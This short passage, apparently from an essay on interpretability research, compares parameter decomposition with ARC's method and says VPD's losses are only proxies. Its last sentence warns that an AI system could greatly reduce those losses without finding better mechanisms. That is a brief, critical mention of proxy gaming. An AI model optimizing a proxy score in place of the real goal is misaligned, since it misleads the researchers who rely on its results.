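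Parameter decomposition can use automation too, and Bushnaq and colleagues already use a language model to label their subcomponents. But it lacks a score as clear as ARC's. VPD's losses are only proxies for simplicity and faithfulness, so an AI system could greatly reduce them without finding better mechanisms.
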